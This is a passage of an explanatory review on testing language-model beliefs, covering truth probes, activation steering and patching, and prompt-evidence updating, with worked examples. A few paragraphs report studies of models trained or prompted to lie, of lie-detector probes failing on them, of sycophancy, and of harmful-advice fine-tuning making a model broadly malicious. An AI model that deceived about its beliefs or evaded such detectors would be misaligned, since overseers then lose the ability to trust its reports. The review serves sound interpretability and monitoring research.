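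### The search for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark tested whether language models represent truth along a single direction across subjects. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, true and false statements from one template separated clearly when they plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation. The direction of separation was often similar across templates, but not always. Statements with "larger than" and "smaller than" separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. In both models, probes trained only on these two kinds of number comparison reached over 95% accuracy on statements about Spanish translations, which is hard to explain by anything specific to numbers.

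They suggested that smaller models may represent something like close association, as between Beijing and China, which goes with truth unless the statement is negated. In a variant of the two-number example, let the first number be 1 for true and −1 for false, and the second 2 for associated and −2 for unassociated. "Paris is in France" is at (1, 2) and "Paris is in Canada" is at (−1, −2), so a mass-mean probe trained on these two has direction (2, 4). The false statement "Paris is not in France" is at (−1, 2), so it scores 6 and the probe classifies it as true. If the training set also includes the negations of both statements, the second number averages to zero among both the true and the false statements, and the direction becomes (2, 0).

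### Failure under negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reported this kind of failure in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. The drop in accuracy described earlier occurred in probes of a type designed by Azaria and Mitchell, who had used only statements without negations. Herrmann and Levinstein later pointed out that the probes failed even after some training on other negated sentences. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) also reports that the scores of Azaria and Mitchell's own probes correlated with sentence length and word frequency.

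Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues that needs no labels and looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. It failed to generalize too, and they argued that the problem was partly conceptual. When a statement is commonly believed, its negation isn't, so a probe could meet the requirement by tracking popular opinion. Adding negations to a labelled training set doesn't rule this out either. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". This is a serious gap for a tester, because a probe for popular opinion would still classify 350°F as true in a model that had come to believe 450°F.

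A probe that disagrees with the facts is not always faulty, though. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that probes trained on true and false statements may capture the model's own judgement, which can be wrong. It applied such probes to models' own answers, and the readings predicted when a model would retract an answer. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to read a model's beliefs rather than the facts, but it also makes a bad probe easier to excuse, since any error can be attributed to a mistaken belief. The tester therefore needs a large set of facts that the model surely knows, so that mistaken beliefs can't explain the probe's errors.

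### Unfamiliar phrasing

When a probe trained on plain sentences fails on sentences full of typos, the model's activations may no longer separate true sentences from false ones, or they may still separate them along a direction the probe has not learned. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested between these explanations by training a new probe on each altered set of statements and testing it on statements altered in the same way. If the new probe also does badly, a mismatch between training and test statements can't be the reason.

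They studied ten models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of statements and questions. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated sentences, reordered clauses in the style of the film character Yoda, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the altered text was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to each successive token. For a model with public training data, they confirmed that statements with high perplexity tended to contain phrases rare in that data. They then compared a linear probe, a probe with three hidden layers, and the probability the model gave to "correct" when asked directly.

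On simple statements in their original form, the linear probe, the non-linear probe and the direct question each had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. AUC fell as perplexity rose, with a regression slope of −0.46 for the linear probe, −0.43 for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for the direct question. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, the non-linear probe's slope was −1.76, and restricting MMLU to questions the model answered correctly did not make the decline less steep. Haller and colleagues describe the slopes as standardized, but a slope can't go below −1 if both variables are standardized, so the figures are more useful for comparing declines than for measuring how much AUC was lost.

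The pattern is less uniform than their summary suggests. On the simple statements, the non-linear slope was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the steepest of all, and −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B. All four of the Gemma model's non-linear slopes were within about one standard error of zero. Some of the loss elsewhere may come from the alterations, since a typo in a city's name can make the statement unreadable. The study also chose each layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, so information that had moved to another layer would count as lost.

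Negation left the AUC of both retrained probes unchanged. Haller and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures came from the trained probes, not from the models' representations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that success under negation depends more on the model than on the probe. But in a set where every sentence is negated, a new probe could still read association and reverse its sign. A stricter test would mix plain and negated sentences and require one probe to classify both.

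### Models speaking in a role

The surrounding text can also affect which statements a probe labels true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true statements from false ones, because identifying the kind of text helped it predict what came next. A truth direction that arises this way might partly reflect how well a statement fits the surrounding text.

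Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, asked what happens to a probe's readings when a model plays a historical figure such as Darwin. They wrote false statements that the person would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and other false ones on the same topics that the person would have rejected. They trained a logistic probe on 800 true and 800 false plain statements, mostly of the kind Marks and Tegmark had used. The probe read the activations at the last token.

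Sturgeon and colleagues had to check that a probe trained on plain text still worked inside a chat. It ranked true statements above false ones with an AUC of 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B. At layers 24 to 30 of the Llama model, however, it did no better than chance, so a tester who had picked one of those layers for its accuracy on plain text would have measured noise. The chat format also shifted the scores at layers where the probe still ranked statements well, so they rescaled the scores to put the average false statement at 0 and the average true one at 1.

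Fine-tuning the Llama model on 300 answers in character made it identify as the character 98.4% of the time, but raised the probe's scores for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When told "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model maintained those beliefs 14.2% of the time. Prompting alone also produced convincing characters with little change in the probe's scores. The model seems to have kept representing modern facts while speaking as someone who didn't know them.

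Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, instead of belief. Their figures give some reason for this concern. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after the fine-tuning, so they must have scored near 0.38 before it, well above the score for an ordinary falsehood. The probe may have been responding to the fact that old scientific errors sound plausible and appear in many books.

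Probes did worse in other tests of role-play and deception. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied eight existing probes to 8,916 answers from models playing characters with false views. Many failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed and used their written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. Probes that had worked on models only prompted to lie did much worse on these models. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

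### From a reading to a belief

If a probe passes all the controls and scores the 350°F claim as true, then the model's activations at that layer and token, for that wording and format, contain information that groups the claim with true statements. A failed probe would show less, because the information might be at another layer or in a form the probe can't detect.

A good probe reading doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers. Testing that requires intervening on the activations. The reading for a claim can also flip within a conversation. Testers have also trained probes adversarially against implanted facts to see whether signs of the implant remain.

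A high score also doesn't show how much support the belief has, as with the newcomer's and the veteran's coins, because the labels "true" and "false" don't train the probe to detect support.

Sturgeon and colleagues provide some evidence on how well scores predict resistance to a challenge. In the fine-tuned characters, the rate at which a model defended a statement rose from about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the mean score to 27% for those one above. The relationship was weak, with an average correlation of 0.21. Scores were an even weaker guide when comparing different kinds of training. A more intensive form of character training raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by 0.124, and the Llama model defended them 62% of the time. Training on harmful advice, which can make a model broadly malicious, raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities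 by 0.28, yet that model defended only 56% of a wider set of falsehoods. This comparison is rough because the statements differed. The challenge also contained no evidence, so the results show how well scores predict resistance to pressure, not how the models would respond to a good reason to change their minds.

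## Changing activations to see whether the belief is used

To find out whether a model uses a belief that a probe can read, a tester changes the activations partway through a computation, lets the model finish, and checks whether the answer changes.

### Patching, steering and removal

Suppose a model reads "Cakes bake at 350°F. True or false?" and answers "true". The tester records the log-odds of "true", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "false", and then changes the model's activations.

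Patching means copying activations from another run. The tester first runs the prompt with 450°F in place of 350°F, which makes a statement the model calls false, and saves the activations from one layer at the full stop after the statement. The tester then runs the 350°F prompt up to that layer, replaces the activations at the full stop with the saved ones, and runs the remaining layers. If the log-odds fall, something in the copied activations affected them. It may not have been information about truth, though, because those activations also carry information about the temperature.

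Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the original list of activations, α sets the strength, and v is often the direction of a mass-mean probe. A negative α pushes the activations towards "false". *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of models that process speech, describes a careful version of this method. The model runs normally up to one layer, then the tester adds the direction at the position where the model will answer and changes nothing else.

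Removal deletes whatever the activations say along a direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studied how models settle on a language to write in, gives the formula

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d,

where d is the direction scaled to length 1 and μ is the average activation. Afterwards every statement has the same value along d. A model that relies on this direction should then find it harder to tell true statements from false ones.

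These tests can give a different result from a probe. For example, suppose a true statement has activation (1, 1) and a false one has (−1, −1), and the later layers do not use the first number and set the log-odds of "true" to twice the second.

| Change to the true statement | Activation | Log-odds of "true" | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Patch in the false statement's activation | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0.12 |
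| Steer with v = (2, 2), α = −0.5 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Steer with v = (2, 0), α = −1 | (−1, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Remove the first number | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Remove the second number | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |

A probe that reads only the first number classifies every statement correctly, but changing that number doesn't affect the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found something similar in real networks that count objects in images. Probes could read the count from the final layer's activations for the objects, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

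### Controls

Any large enough disturbance can change an answer, so the tester should repeat the test with pushes of the same size in random directions. Activations usually contain thousands of numbers, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one being tested. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction for correct answers on 200 questions and used it to steer the model on 617 others. The difference between the strongest pushes in opposite directions was 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for one chosen to be perpendicular.

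Pushing activations the opposite way should also have the opposite effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correctness direction that failed this check. Its effects depended on the size of the push but not on its sign, and the few answers that flipped came mostly from the same handful of borderline questions.

If an intervention changes nothing, the tester needs to know whether it could have worked at all. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a preliminary check steered models at the point where they gave their answer and changed none of 400 answers, so the paper treats its steering results as uninterpretable. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that steering along a direction associated with an action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction, even though probes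 could read the action very well from the same activations. The paper does not conclude that those activations are irrelevant, because it tested only certain layers and directions and had no direction known to work in that model.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that truth directions specific to one domain mostly steered Llama 8B better than a general one did. So a general truth probe may be good enough for monitoring but work poorly for changing the model's answers.

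The tester should also ask unrelated questions. If the model now denies that Paris is in France, the intervention has made it say "false" more often and reveals little about its beliefs about cakes. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, recommends testing paraphrases and matched statements with opposite labels. It would also help to ask "Is this statement false?", because the same belief would then require the opposite answer.

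Finally, the tester should try several layers and strengths, since a weak push may do nothing and a strong one may produce gibberish. As with probes, the tester should choose among these settings using questions that are not in the final test. The chosen setting may still not work in other contexts, because the same steering can have opposite effects in an empty prompt and late in a conversation.

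### Two models with readable beliefs

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used both probes and interventions on a task where the right way to revise beliefs is known. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user, then sees which one the user preferred. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each feature a fixed weight from −1 to 1, so someone with −1 for price strongly prefers cheap flights. The assistant has to infer these weights from the user's choices.

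A program that follows Bayes' rule can do this exactly. It keeps a probability for every possible set of weights, updates those probabilities after each choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected value to the user. By the fifth round it picks the user's favourite only 81% of the time, because four choices don't always determine the weights.

Both main models started as Gemma 2 9B and had the same fine-tuning except for the target. One learned to give the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its reasonable mistakes. The other, the "oracle" model, learned to give the user's true favourite, which nobody could have inferred in early rounds. On new users, the Bayes-trained model agreed with the program 84% of the time and the oracle-trained model 69%, where chance is 33%.

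Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the program's probabilities for each weight from the models' activations. They scored the probes by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. For the belief held after four rounds, the best score was 0.25 in the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 in the oracle-trained one. Guessing that every value was equally likely scored 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. So the probes could read beliefs about the user from both models, and the Bayes-trained model's beliefs were closer to the program's.

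These readings don't explain why the oracle-trained model did worse. It might have acted on slightly worse beliefs, or it might have made little use of its beliefs. A more accurate belief reading on a given case also didn't predict that a model's choice probabilities would be closer to the program's. That doesn't show the beliefs were unused, because a model with perfect beliefs can still choose wrongly when two flights are nearly equal in value.

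To test use, they built a typical activation for each extreme belief, such as "this user hates long flights", by averaging over the 500 training cases where the program held that belief most strongly. They then blended it into the model's own activations,

h′ = (1 − α)h + αv, with α = 0.5,

just after the fourth round's feedback and for the next 32 tokens, in layers 18 to 25. They made the matching change to the program's beliefs and checked whether the model's recommendation changed in the same cases and to the same flight.

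The program changed its recommendation in only 31% to 38% of cases, so a model that never changed its own could have looked quite accurate. The paper therefore uses balanced accuracy, which averages two rates: the share of cases needing a change in which the model made the right change, and the share needing no change in which it kept its recommendation. A model that never changes scores 0.5. The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the oracle-trained model 0.52. (The paper's breakdown by feature averages to 0.54 for the oracle-trained model, still close to chance.) A random vector of the same size hardly ever changed the Bayes-trained model's recommendation.

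The intervention had to be large to work reliably. In a preliminary search on one feature, the settings above produced the right change in 82% of the cases that needed one, but this fell to 24% with four tokens instead of 32. Completely replacing the activations raised the rate to 96%, but also caused more changes where there should have been none. Adding a direction worked much less well than blending, with a balanced accuracy of at most 0.59. A tester who had tried only a small edit, or only additive steering, might have concluded that the model made little use of its beliefs.

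The probes could also read the belief in the upper layers, but the same intervention had no effect there, presumably because the model had already used the belief.

It's less clear that the oracle-trained model ignores its beliefs. The researchers chose the layers and tokens to suit the Bayes-trained model, and the oracle-trained model may use its beliefs at other layers or tokens. When they patched the Bayes-trained model's typical activations into the oracle-trained model, its score rose from 0.52 to 0.61, so it could make some use of a belief placed there. Patching the oracle-trained model's activations into the Bayes-trained model lowered that model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. The two models may also represent the same belief slightly differently, which would make patches between them less effective.

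Another test also suggests that the oracle-trained model didn't fully use the information it held about the user. The researchers took the beliefs they had read with probes and fed them into the program's formula for choosing flights. This raised agreement with the program by 9 percentage points for the oracle-trained model, to 78%, but by only 2 points for the Bayes-trained one, to 86%.

The main intervention result depends on the model. It was weaker when repeated with a Bayes-trained Llama 3.1 8B and near chance with Qwen 2.5 7B, although probes could read the beliefs in both models.

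### Withdrawing a wrong answer

Steering can also change whether a model withdraws an answer it has just given. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia asked models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". A model might answer "Hillary Clinton", even though it gives a different birthplace when asked where she was born. They kept wrong answers of this kind, added a similar number of right ones, and let the model continue writing after each. Llama 3.1 8B withdrew only 26% of its wrong answers, but 90% of the answers it withdrew were wrong.

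The steering direction was computed from right and wrong answers to general trivia and science questions, none of which involved retraction. It was added or subtracted at the last token of the model's answer, in layers 6 to 14. Steering towards "incorrect" raised the share of wrong answers the model withdrew from 26% to 93%, and steering towards "correct" cut it to 0.7%. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain these opposite effects.

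But the steered model was no better at spotting its mistakes. Only 52% of the answers it withdrew after being steered towards "incorrect" were wrong, about the same as if it had withdrawn answers at random. The figures imply that it also withdrew roughly 87% of its right answers. Steering made the model withdraw answers regardless of what it knew about the politician's birthplace.

Steering worked partly by changing whether the model kept writing after its answer. Without steering, Llama stopped right after the answer 74% of the time, which left no room for a retraction. Steering towards "incorrect" almost eliminated these stops. Yang and Jia therefore repeated the test with the word "is" added after each answer, so that the model had to continue. Llama then withdrew 57% of wrong answers without steering, 97% when steered towards "incorrect" and 32% when steered towards "correct".

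They also copied parts of the steered computation into an unsteered run. In a transformer, attention weights determine how much a token draws on each earlier token, and value vectors carry the content. With "is" added, copying the steered attention weights raised withdrawals only to 59%, while copying the value vectors raised them to 98%. Steering seems to have worked mainly by changing how the model represented the answer, and less by changing how much the model attended to it.

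A test on mathematics problems shows why steering in both directions is useful. Yang and Jia took 188 problems that Llama had got wrong and steered its activations around the point of its first mistake. Steering towards "incorrect" led to the right final answer in 38% of cases, but steering towards "correct" also did so in 18%. Nearly half of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from disturbing the computation, regardless of direction.

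### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention meant to change one belief can fail to change it fully, or can change other things too. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures both problems with validation probes, trained on different data than the probes used to design the intervention.

Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the validation probe's output after the intervention and the target output. If the intervention is meant to make the 350°F claim false and the probe then gives "false" a probability of 0.8, completeness is 0.8. Selectivity, which has a different meaning here from Hewitt and Liang's, measures how little the probe outputs for other properties change. If a probe's probability that the statement is about food falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the largest possible change was 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or 0.78.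 Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, here 0.79. It is low if either one is low, so an intervention that changes nothing earns no credit, even though it is perfectly selective.

Canby and colleagues compared six intervention methods on BERT, an early language model, using sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". BERT has to choose "locks" over "lock" because the subject is singular. The methods tried to change or remove the subject's number in BERT's activations without affecting the number of the nearby noun, "keys". The table shows four of the methods at their most reliable settings in the final layer.

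| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves activations along linear directions to the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Uses gradients to push a nonlinear probe to the opposite value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Repeatedly finds and removes linear directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes a small set of linear directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

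The removal methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer. INLP and AlterRep used the same classifiers, so the difference between them comes from how they used the directions those classifiers found. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal creates activations that match no possible input. Swapping "boy" for "boys" changes the subject's number, but no English sentence has a subject without number. This also makes the low scores harder to interpret, because the validation probes were not trained on such activations.

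No method was reliable in every layer. The gradient-based methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. The study covers one small model and a simple grammatical property, so the exact scores may not apply to beliefs in large models. But a tester who removes a truth direction and sees no change should check with a newly trained probe that the information is gone. Where possible, it seems better to replace a belief with another than to try to erase it.

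### Asking the model about its own state

Some researchers have read the results of interventions as evidence that models monitor themselves and can report when someone has changed their beliefs. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that simpler explanations fit those results.

One experiment they re-examine, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, gave a model prompts that conflicted with facts it knew, such as a prompt that favoured Rome when the model knew that the capital of France is Paris. The experimenters measured from the activations how strongly the model represented each answer, sorted the strengths into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from examples. Injecting a vector for "Rome" made the model predict a stronger belief in Rome and a weaker one in Paris, so it seemed to notice a change in its own beliefs.

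Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the word embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers never saw the rest of the prompt or any sign of a conflict, yet they predicted the groups at least as well as the models had. For the known answer, for example, their accuracy was 0.50 against the model's 0.46 with Llama 3 70B, and 0.57 against 0.48 with Gemma 3 27B. The model's answers might therefore have depended on something about the names, perhaps how common they are, and the injected vector would have disturbed its estimate of that. These results don't prove that the model worked this way, but they show that the task didn't require introspection.

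In other experiments, models seemed to detect when a researcher had steered their activations. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they didn't steer the model but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B still often reported that someone had altered their activations. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. They may have detected only that something was unusual. A tester therefore shouldn't rely on the model's own account to confirm that an intervention changed a belief.

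### Imposed beliefs and evidence

Even a clean intervention starts with a belief the tester put there. Patching in activations from the 450°F prompt shows how the model behaves when it processes a different sentence, not how it would respond to a report that 350°F is wrong. A strong steering vector may also produce activations that no prompt would. Tsvilodub and colleagues came closer to how a model would ordinarily form a belief, because they averaged activations from runs in which users' choices had supported it. But their patch still skipped the step in which the model forms the belief from those choices.

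A tester can steer the model and then give it evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) did something like this with Llama 3.1 8B. As the number of examples in the prompt grew, the model's behaviour changed along an S-shaped curve, and steering shifted the curve. The paper explains this by treating steering as a change to the belief state that the examples then update. On that account, steering can change how many examples the model needs to reach the same behaviour, but the experimenter still has to supply the examples to learn how the model responds to them.

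In Helton's example, Sheryl has a brain lesion that stops her giving up the belief that the farmer's market is on Fridays. If a surgeon could switch her belief to Sunday, she might turn up on Sunday to shop. That would show that the belief guides what she does, but she would still be unable to learn the new day from a flyer.

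## Giving the model evidence in the prompt

To see how a model responds to a reason for changing its mind, a tester can put evidence in the prompt and compare the model's credence with and without it.

Suppose the claim is that a certain cake bakes better at 325°F than at 350°F. The tester asks the model for its credence, then asks again in a new conversation that includes a test kitchen's report. The conversation is new because a model that can see its first answer might stick to it for consistency. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, the evidence instead comes in a second message, after the model has answered. This is closer to how users correct models, but the second answer then reflects both the evidence and any tendency to stick to the first answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports similar patterns from both versions in four frontier models.

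The evidence should have a known strength, and one way to set it is to describe the source's record. If a kitchen judges such claims correctly eight times out of nine, whether they are true or false, it is eight times as likely to support a true claim as a false one, which is a likelihood ratio of 8. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* also told models what percentage of earlier questions a source had got right, and they followed the source more often as the percentage rose. The strength also depends on the number of possible answers. A source that is right 80% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 4 on a true-or-false question, but 36 on a question with ten options if its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones.

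### One update in odds and decibans

Say the model starts with a credence of 0.2 that 325°F is better, so the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The kitchen then reports in favour of 325°F, with a likelihood ratio of 8. By Bayes' rule the new odds are

0.25 × 8 = 2,

which is a credence of 2/3, or about 0.67.

Decibans (dB) turn this multiplication into addition. To convert odds or a likelihood ratio to decibans, take the base-10 logarithm and multiply by ten. Odds of 0.25 are −6.02 dB and a ratio of 8 is 9.03 dB, so the new odds are

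−6.02 + 9.03 = 3.01 dB,

which is 2 again. Decibans also make updates in opposite directions comparable. If the kitchen had reported against 325°F with the same reliability, the credence should have fallen from 0.2 to 0.03. That is a fall of 0.17, compared with a rise of 0.47 for the favourable report, yet each is an update of 9.03 dB. A tester who looked only at the raw changes might think the model was neglecting evidence against the claim.

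If the report is split into two parts with likelihood ratios of 2 and 4, an ideal reasoner reaches the same final credence whichever part comes first. With the weaker part first, the odds go from 0.25 to 0.5 to 2, and the credence goes from 0.20 to 0.33 to 0.67. With the stronger part first, the odds go from 0.25 to 1 to 2, and the credence goes from 0.20 to 0.50 to 0.67. The ratios multiply like this only if the two parts are independent given whether the claim is true. If the second part only repeats the first, it should have no further effect, and a model whose credence moves again has counted the same evidence twice.

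The tester then repeats the measurement with other texts in place of the report, keeping the length and style as similar as possible.

| Text added to the prompt | What an ideal reasoner's credence would be |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Irrelevant text, such as a history of cake tins | 0.20 |
| Bare contradiction, such as "Are you sure?" | About 0.20 |
| Weak evidence for the claim (ratio 1.5) | 0.27 |
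| Strong evidence for the claim (ratio 8) | 0.67 |
| Strong evidence against the claim (ratio 1/8) | 0.03 |

Irrelevant text shows how much the answer changes just because the prompt is longer or contains more about cakes. A contradiction may be slightly informative, since people who object are sometimes right, so a small change would be reasonable. Weak evidence tests whether the answer depends on how strong a report is or only on whether the prompt includes one. Evidence against the claim can reveal whether the model raises its credence whenever the prompt discusses the claim.

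### Eliciting the credence

The easiest method, which works with any chatbot, is to ask the model for a probability, but the answers are coarse. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) collected about 13,000 stated probabilities from each of several models in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, and each model used fewer than 100 different values. One model they had trained to state accurate probabilities repeated its previous number after 68% of new findings. A tester could easily mistake rounding for a failure to respond to weak evidence.

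A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can compare those of "true" and "false" as the next token. This can reveal a shift too small to change the answer. It works less well if the model reasons in writing first, because the final token then mostly follows the conclusion the model has just written.

The tester can also ask the same question many times and count the answers, but this becomes uninformative when the model is nearly certain. A model that gives an answer 90% of the time will give it 30 times in a row about once in 24 attempts, so 30 identical answers don't distinguish a credence of 0.9 from one of 0.999, which are about 20 decibans apart. The frequency of an answer also isn't necessarily the model's credence, since a model that was 60% confident and always named the likelier option would give the same answer all 30 times.

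Whether a model seems to respond to evidence can depend on how the question is asked. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) wrote 36 scenarios with claims such as "The patient should receive antibiotics" and asked small models for a probability, a choice (oppose, uncertain or support) and a recommendation on a five-point scale. They scored choices and recommendations from −1 to 1, based on how much more often the answer was closer to the conclusion the evidence favoured with the evidence than without it. Qwen3-8B scored 0.35 on choices but −0.04 on recommendations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

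Llama 3.1 8B moved its stated probability towards the evidence by an average of only 0.6 points out of 100. It tended to raise its probability when the evidence supported the claim, but it often did so when the evidence opposed the claim too. If it had been tested only with supporting evidence, it would have looked much more responsive.

A single reading can also be noisy. When Guo and Cui asked Llama the same question three times, the stated probabilities had a median standard deviation of 11.6 points, while for Qwen and Gemma 3 12B the median was zero. Near 50%, a difference of 11.6 points looks like an update of about 2 dB, even with no new evidence. Averaging several answers reduces this noise. Asking about both the claim and its negation helps to catch a different error, because a model may give a probability for the wrong proposition. Gemma's answers on negated claims appeared to move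 against the evidence until Guo and Cui changed the answer form to name the proposition beside each field.

### Order and conflict in scientific evidence

Igoe and colleagues built a large test from published results on how drugs affect genes in cancer cells, which genes those cells depend on, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Each case pairs a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in one line of cancer cells, with a held-out experiment, which supports the hypothesis in half of the cases. The prompt gives the model up to 16 related findings, and the model outputs a probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. To study revision, Igoe and colleagues took 256 cases from each field and asked for this probability before any findings and again after each of the 16. The change after each finding, in decibans, is the weight the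 model gives that finding.

Igoe and colleagues tested two frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in July and August 2026. Both could tell better hypotheses from worse ones, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but their stated probabilities were too low on average. Their Brier scores (the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better) were 0.28 and 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 0.5. Igoe and colleagues also trained three versions of an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to give accurate probabilities. Of these versions, called Ibis0, one answers at once, one reasons in writing first, and one is a classifier that outputs a number directly instead of writing it. Their Brier scores were between 0.18 and 0.21.

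On average, every model, trained or not, raised its credence after supporting findings and lowered it after refuting ones. To judge the size of these changes, Igoe and colleagues compared them with the outcomes. If a model raises its odds by 6 dB, the odds that the hypothesis turns out to be supported should be 6 dB higher than in cases where the model began at a similar credence and barely moved. They summarized the comparison as a slope, which is 1 when updates are the right size and below 1 when they are too large. Every slope was below 1. It was 0.13 for the original Qwen model answering immediately, which means its updates were about eight times too large, and 0.89 for the Ibis0 version that answers immediately. The slopes for the two frontier models fell between these.

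Some of this overreaction may be random variation between answers, which looks like updating that the outcomes don't justify because Igoe and colleagues drew only one answer from each model at each stage. Random variation can't explain all of it, since the Ibis0 classifier gives the same number every time and still had a slope of only 0.41. A model can also overreact to single findings and still move little overall, because updates in opposite directions cancel. By the sixteenth finding, Opus 5 had moved towards the truth less than any other model, by an average of 1.39 dB, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4.

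Experts had ranked the kinds of finding by their relevance to the hypothesis, and the models followed this ranking only loosely. The Ibis0 version that answers at once came closest, with correlations of only 0.18 to 0.37. For the drug experiments, Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries than to specific measurements. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the experts' ranking may partly explain the mismatch.

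Two further tests kept the evidence the same but changed its arrangement. In the order test, the researchers placed one persuasive finding first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten findings, with the other nine neutral. They then subtracted the average credence for the three later positions from the credence for the first. A positive result means the finding counted for more when it came first.

The composition test uses the clearest supporting finding in each case and a refuting copy that reverses the direction of the effect. The model receives each finding alone and then both together, in both orders. If the first alone moves a model by 5 dB and the second by −4 dB, the pair should move it by 1 dB. The composition error is the distance between this sum and the shift the pair actually produces.

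| Model | Composition error (dB) | Order effect (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.55 | −0.27 |
| Qwen3, answering at once | 7.54 | +0.69 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | 2.87 | +0.20 |
| Ibis0, answering at once | 0.94 | +0.18 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.98 | −0.27 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 4.16 | +1.01 |

GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to the ideal on both tests, and its order effect was indistinguishable from zero. Opus 5 gave slightly more weight to later findings, but this changes its credence by less than two percentage points when the odds are near even. The composition errors are more serious, since an error of 7.54 decibans is enough to move a credence from 0.50 to 0.85. Reasoning before answering reduced the order effect by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0.

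Both tests measure consistency, and a model that ignored all evidence would score a perfect zero on each, so the tester also has to report how much the model responds to evidence. The classifier had the best Brier score of all the models, but it also had the largest order effect and a larger composition error than either frontier model. A tester who measured only its accuracy on a fixed set of findings would not have seen how much its answer depended on their arrangement.

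### Answers that look certain

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, started with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. By self-consistency, the usual measure, the model was extremely certain of these answers. Adding misleading context reduced its accuracy to 33.8%. For example, it had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other speakers in the prompt agreed on that answer.

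They suspected that an answer would survive better if the model also knew related facts. For each of 2,000 facts, they used another language model to write about eight related questions, which people then helped to check. The neighbour-consistency score is

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

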